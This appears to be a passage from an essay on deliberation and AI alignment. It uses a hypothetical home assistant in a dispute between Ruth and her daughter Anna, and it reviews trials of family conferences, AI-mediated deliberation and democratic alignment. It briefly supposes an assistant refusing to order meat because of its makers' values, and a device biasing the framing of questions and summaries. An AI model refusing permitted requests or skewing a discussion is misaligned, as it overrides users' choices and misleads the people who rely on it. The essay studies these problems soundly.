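Family group conferences are the closest established practice. They spread from New Zealand, which made them part of its child protection law in 1989. Professionals explain their concerns to a child's relatives and friends, then leave the room while the family makes its own plan. Coram, a children's charity, tested the conferences in England with families at risk of going to court over a child's care (*Randomised Controlled Trial of Family Group Conferencing at Pre-Proceedings Stage*, 2023). A year later, 36% of children whose families had been referred for a conference were in care, compared with 45% of those whose families had not. A meeting can therefore change what happens to a family, but these families faced a court case if they did nothing, which is a much stronger reason to take part than an argument over a home assistant.

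Older people may be less keen on such conferences. In *"You Don't Show Everyone Your Weakness"* (2015), Metze and colleagues asked older adults in the Netherlands about using them to regain control over their lives. Many were embarrassed to ask for help, reluctant to open up about their problems, and afraid that a conference would take control away from them. Ruth might also feel ambushed by a meeting about her medical information, even if the device proposed it politely.

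Joling and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 192 family carers of people with dementia to usual care or to a programme that included several meetings with relatives and friends (*Does a Family Meetings Intervention Prevent Depression and Anxiety in Family Caregivers of Dementia Patients?*). The meetings didn't reduce the number of carers who developed depression or an anxiety disorder over the following year.

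Families in intensive care often have to decide for someone who can't speak. *Effect of Palliative Care-Led Meetings for Families of Patients With Chronic Critical Illness* (Carson et al., 2016) tested meetings led by palliative care specialists. The trial found no reduction in relatives' anxiety or depression after three months, and their symptoms of post-traumatic stress were somewhat worse. This is a reason not to assume that more talking always helps, but it doesn't show that discussing a disagreement is harmful, because the meetings mostly provided information and support.

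These trials measured whether children went into care and how carers felt. To find out whether deliberation suits Ruth, researchers would have to test whether people like her still endorse the decisions reached a month later, and whether they felt free to refuse.

### Deliberation on a larger scale

Two experiments from 2024 used language models to help much larger numbers of people find common ground. In the first, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the "Habermas Machine", described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. Small groups in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on political questions. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to pick one. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

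More than 5,000 people took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. But group members never talked to one another directly, and the system still chose between drafts by applying a formula to rankings it had predicted. Endorsing a statement about politics is also easier than agreeing to something that affects one's own week.

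In the second experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a language model and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the popular ones into a constitution and trained a model on it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic, and was about as capable. However, participants couldn't reply to one another, so the process was closer to aggregation than to deliberation.

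Makers have since continued to ask for opinions but have made the final decisions themselves. In *Collective Alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others. Anthropic itself wrote the constitution it published in January 2026.

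Critics doubt that such exercises are democratic. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examined crowdsourcing moral judgements, training models on human feedback, and training them on a written constitution. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, report that Schuster and Kilov concluded that none of these approaches is democratic, and reply that this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding. The three approaches are ways of getting a system to follow norms, whoever chose them. For example, either experts or everyone affected could write the constitution.

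That distinction seems right, but it doesn't show that any existing exercise was democratic. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the researchers still decided which question to ask, whom to invite and how to turn the votes into principles.

Steingrüber and Baum have their own doubts about the main argument for democratic alignment, which is that it prevents makers from coercing users. Their example is an assistant that refuses to order meat because of its makers' values. The refusal isn't coercion if the user can easily use another assistant or go to a shop, but it may be if everyone has to shop through that assistant. They therefore argue that keeping several differently aligned systems available could prevent coercion without a vote. This argument applies to Ruth if she can ring the clinic herself, but not if the clinic accepts bookings only through the device.

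They also point out that a democratic procedure needs a justification too. Someone must decide that everyone gets an equal say, and people who disagree can reasonably ask why. Anna might think the daughter who does all the work should get more say. When people disagree deeply, they may agree only on principles too weak to guide the device. A family could unanimously adopt "keep Mum safe and respect her wishes" and still not know what to do about the clinic.

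### What transfers to a home

Some arguments for public participation are stronger when more people take part, such as the argument that a group can judge better than its individual members. If each person is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time, but a majority of three is right only about 65% of the time. Anna and Ruth also aren't independent, since they have been influencing each other for decades. Steingrüber and Baum add that this argument assumes there is a right answer, which is doubtful when people disagree about values.

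Public exercises are better suited to setting the maker's defaults than to settling one family's dispute. Thousands of older people and caretakers could help decide whether home assistants should report falls to relatives unless the user objects. Ruth could then start from a default that people like her had helped choose, and change it if it didn't suit her.

A family has an advantage over a panel of strangers because its members know one another and live with the results. They can try an arrangement for two weeks and see how it works. But they also bring old quarrels and debts into the discussion, and they can't get away from the disagreement afterwards.

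### Problems with talking it through

Some decisions can't wait for a meeting. If Ruth has fallen and can't get up, the device should call for help under a rule she accepted earlier, and any discussion can come later. But claims of urgency deserve some suspicion. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* describes how the American government cut short debate over invading Iraq in 2003 in the face of an "alleged imminent threat". If Anna says there is no time to consult her mother because the clinic will release the slot at noon, the device can check with the clinic and perhaps get an extension.

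A more serious problem is that Anna may dominate the conversation. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) presents Cohen's argument that gross inequalities of power undermine confidence that reasoning will prevail. He adds that people who can easily walk away from the result are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoning together. His example is a company that can move its investment elsewhere when workers want to discuss labour standards. Anna has a similar way out if she can use her password to change the settings whenever the conversation goes badly.

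The device can prevent that by freezing the disputed settings until the discussion ends. Ruth can bring a friend, and the device can ask her privately before the meeting what she wants and afterwards whether she still agrees. But she will still need Anna to drive her to the shops. If she gives in for that reason, the record will show an agreement she never really made. This is probably the best reason not to let a meeting take away rights Ruth already had.

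Giving reasons can also mean giving up privacy. Ruth may want to hide her records because of something in them, and she can't explain this to Anna without revealing it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models people who tell AI representatives about themselves so that a group decision will suit them better. If Alice and Bob want different things, Alice starts to reveal her preferences once Bob has revealed enough to pull the decision away from her. If they want similar things, she relies on him to do the revealing. A dispute could similarly push Ruth to disclose more than she would like just to keep up with Anna. She needs to be able to decline to explain without losing the dispute as a result.

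Some choices shouldn't be up for discussion. If the device called a meeting every time Anna disliked her mother's plans, Ruth would have to defend her lunches to other people. Even if the meetings always ended in her favour, they would be an intrusion. Ruth may still welcome advice on her own choices. Discussion isn't an intrusion when she asks for it and can end it, and hearing others' views before deciding for herself is close to supported decision-making.

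The device can also influence the discussion if it writes the question. "How can we help Ruth attend her appointment?" assumes that she should go, while "Does Ruth have to go?" makes the visit sound like a punishment. The device could also choose the order of the options, which decided the result in the voting cycle, or summarise Anna's fluent argument at length and Ruth's hesitant one in a line. Human mediators can do the same, but one maker's device could repeat the same bias in thousands of homes. Ruth and Anna should be able to correct the question and the summaries of their own views before anyone relies on them. They could also switch the device off and talk without it.

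### Who counts as affected?

Letting the people affected decide requires knowing who they are. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin points out that we can't know this before choosing who decides, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who decides and which options they consider. To leave no one out, the group would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which Goodin thinks could mean giving nearly everyone a say in nearly everything.

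Ruth's family could soon face this problem. If the question is whether she attends the clinic, the meeting might include Ruth, Anna and perhaps the nurse. If someone suggests that Ruth could move in with Anna instead of living alone, Anna's husband and children also have a lot at stake. The patient who would get Ruth's slot if she cancelled has an interest too, but nobody would invite a stranger to discuss Ruth's memory.

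Goodin considers, as one alternative, limiting what a group may decide so that it can't do much to outsiders. This suits a household better than bringing more people into the discussion. The family could decide only how the device behaves towards those present, and would have to ask anyone else before committing their time, money or private information. Under this rule, Ruth's friend doesn't need a vote on whether to cancel lunch, but the device should tell her promptly if it's cancelled. The device can't promise the neighbour's help with shopping until he agrees.

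This doesn't fully solve Goodin's problem, because someone has to set the limits. For a home device, the law and the maker will usually have set them before the family first meets. A family can still challenge those limits, but not by a vote among the people the limits favour.

### A veto or an equal voice

If everyone has an equal vote, Anna and the nurse can outvote Ruth and send her to the clinic, since both prefer going to cancelling. Without the nurse, Ruth and Anna would tie. Adding a third person to break the tie lets that person decide about Ruth's life, and the result may depend on who chooses the third person, since Anna might suggest the nurse and Ruth might suggest her friend.

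A veto would let Ruth block a result whatever the others want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of copyright holders, who might have a veto over a system that copies their work even if most people would enjoy the copies. They suggest that mutual respect could justify such a veto, or that everyone might favour the policy once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. Ruth's claim over her own body and medical information seems at least as strong as an author's claim over a story.

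Ruth's veto has to cover what others do to her or with her information, whichever option is the default. If it covered only changes to the calendar, and the visit stayed there until everyone agreed to remove it, Ruth couldn't use her veto to remove the visit, and Anna could keep it there by refusing to agree.

| Matter | With an equal vote each | With a veto for anyone whose body, time, home or information is involved |
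|---|---|---|
| Ruth's clinic visit | Anna and the nurse can commit her to going. | Ruth can refuse to go. |
| Ruth's medical information | The others can share it without her consent. | It stays private unless Ruth agrees. |
| Driving Ruth on Tuesdays | Ruth and her friend can commit Anna to driving. | Anna can refuse to drive. |
| Ruth moving in with Anna | Anna's family can outvote Ruth. | Either woman can prevent the move. |

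Deliberation can still be worthwhile if Ruth has a veto, even though she can ignore every argument. Adults often discuss their medical appointments with relatives without giving them a vote, and sometimes change their minds. Anna might even be more persuasive if her mother didn't have to worry about being overruled. But the veto means that Anna has to convince Ruth, and convincing the nurse isn't enough.

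Vetoes work badly for things that people have to share. If each resident could block changes to the laundry room timetable, whoever liked the existing one would never have to compromise. An equal voice is fairer there, with a vote or a rota if discussion fails. Ruth and Anna each need to be able to refuse to live together, but if they both agree to it, they will need an equal say in setting the thermostat.
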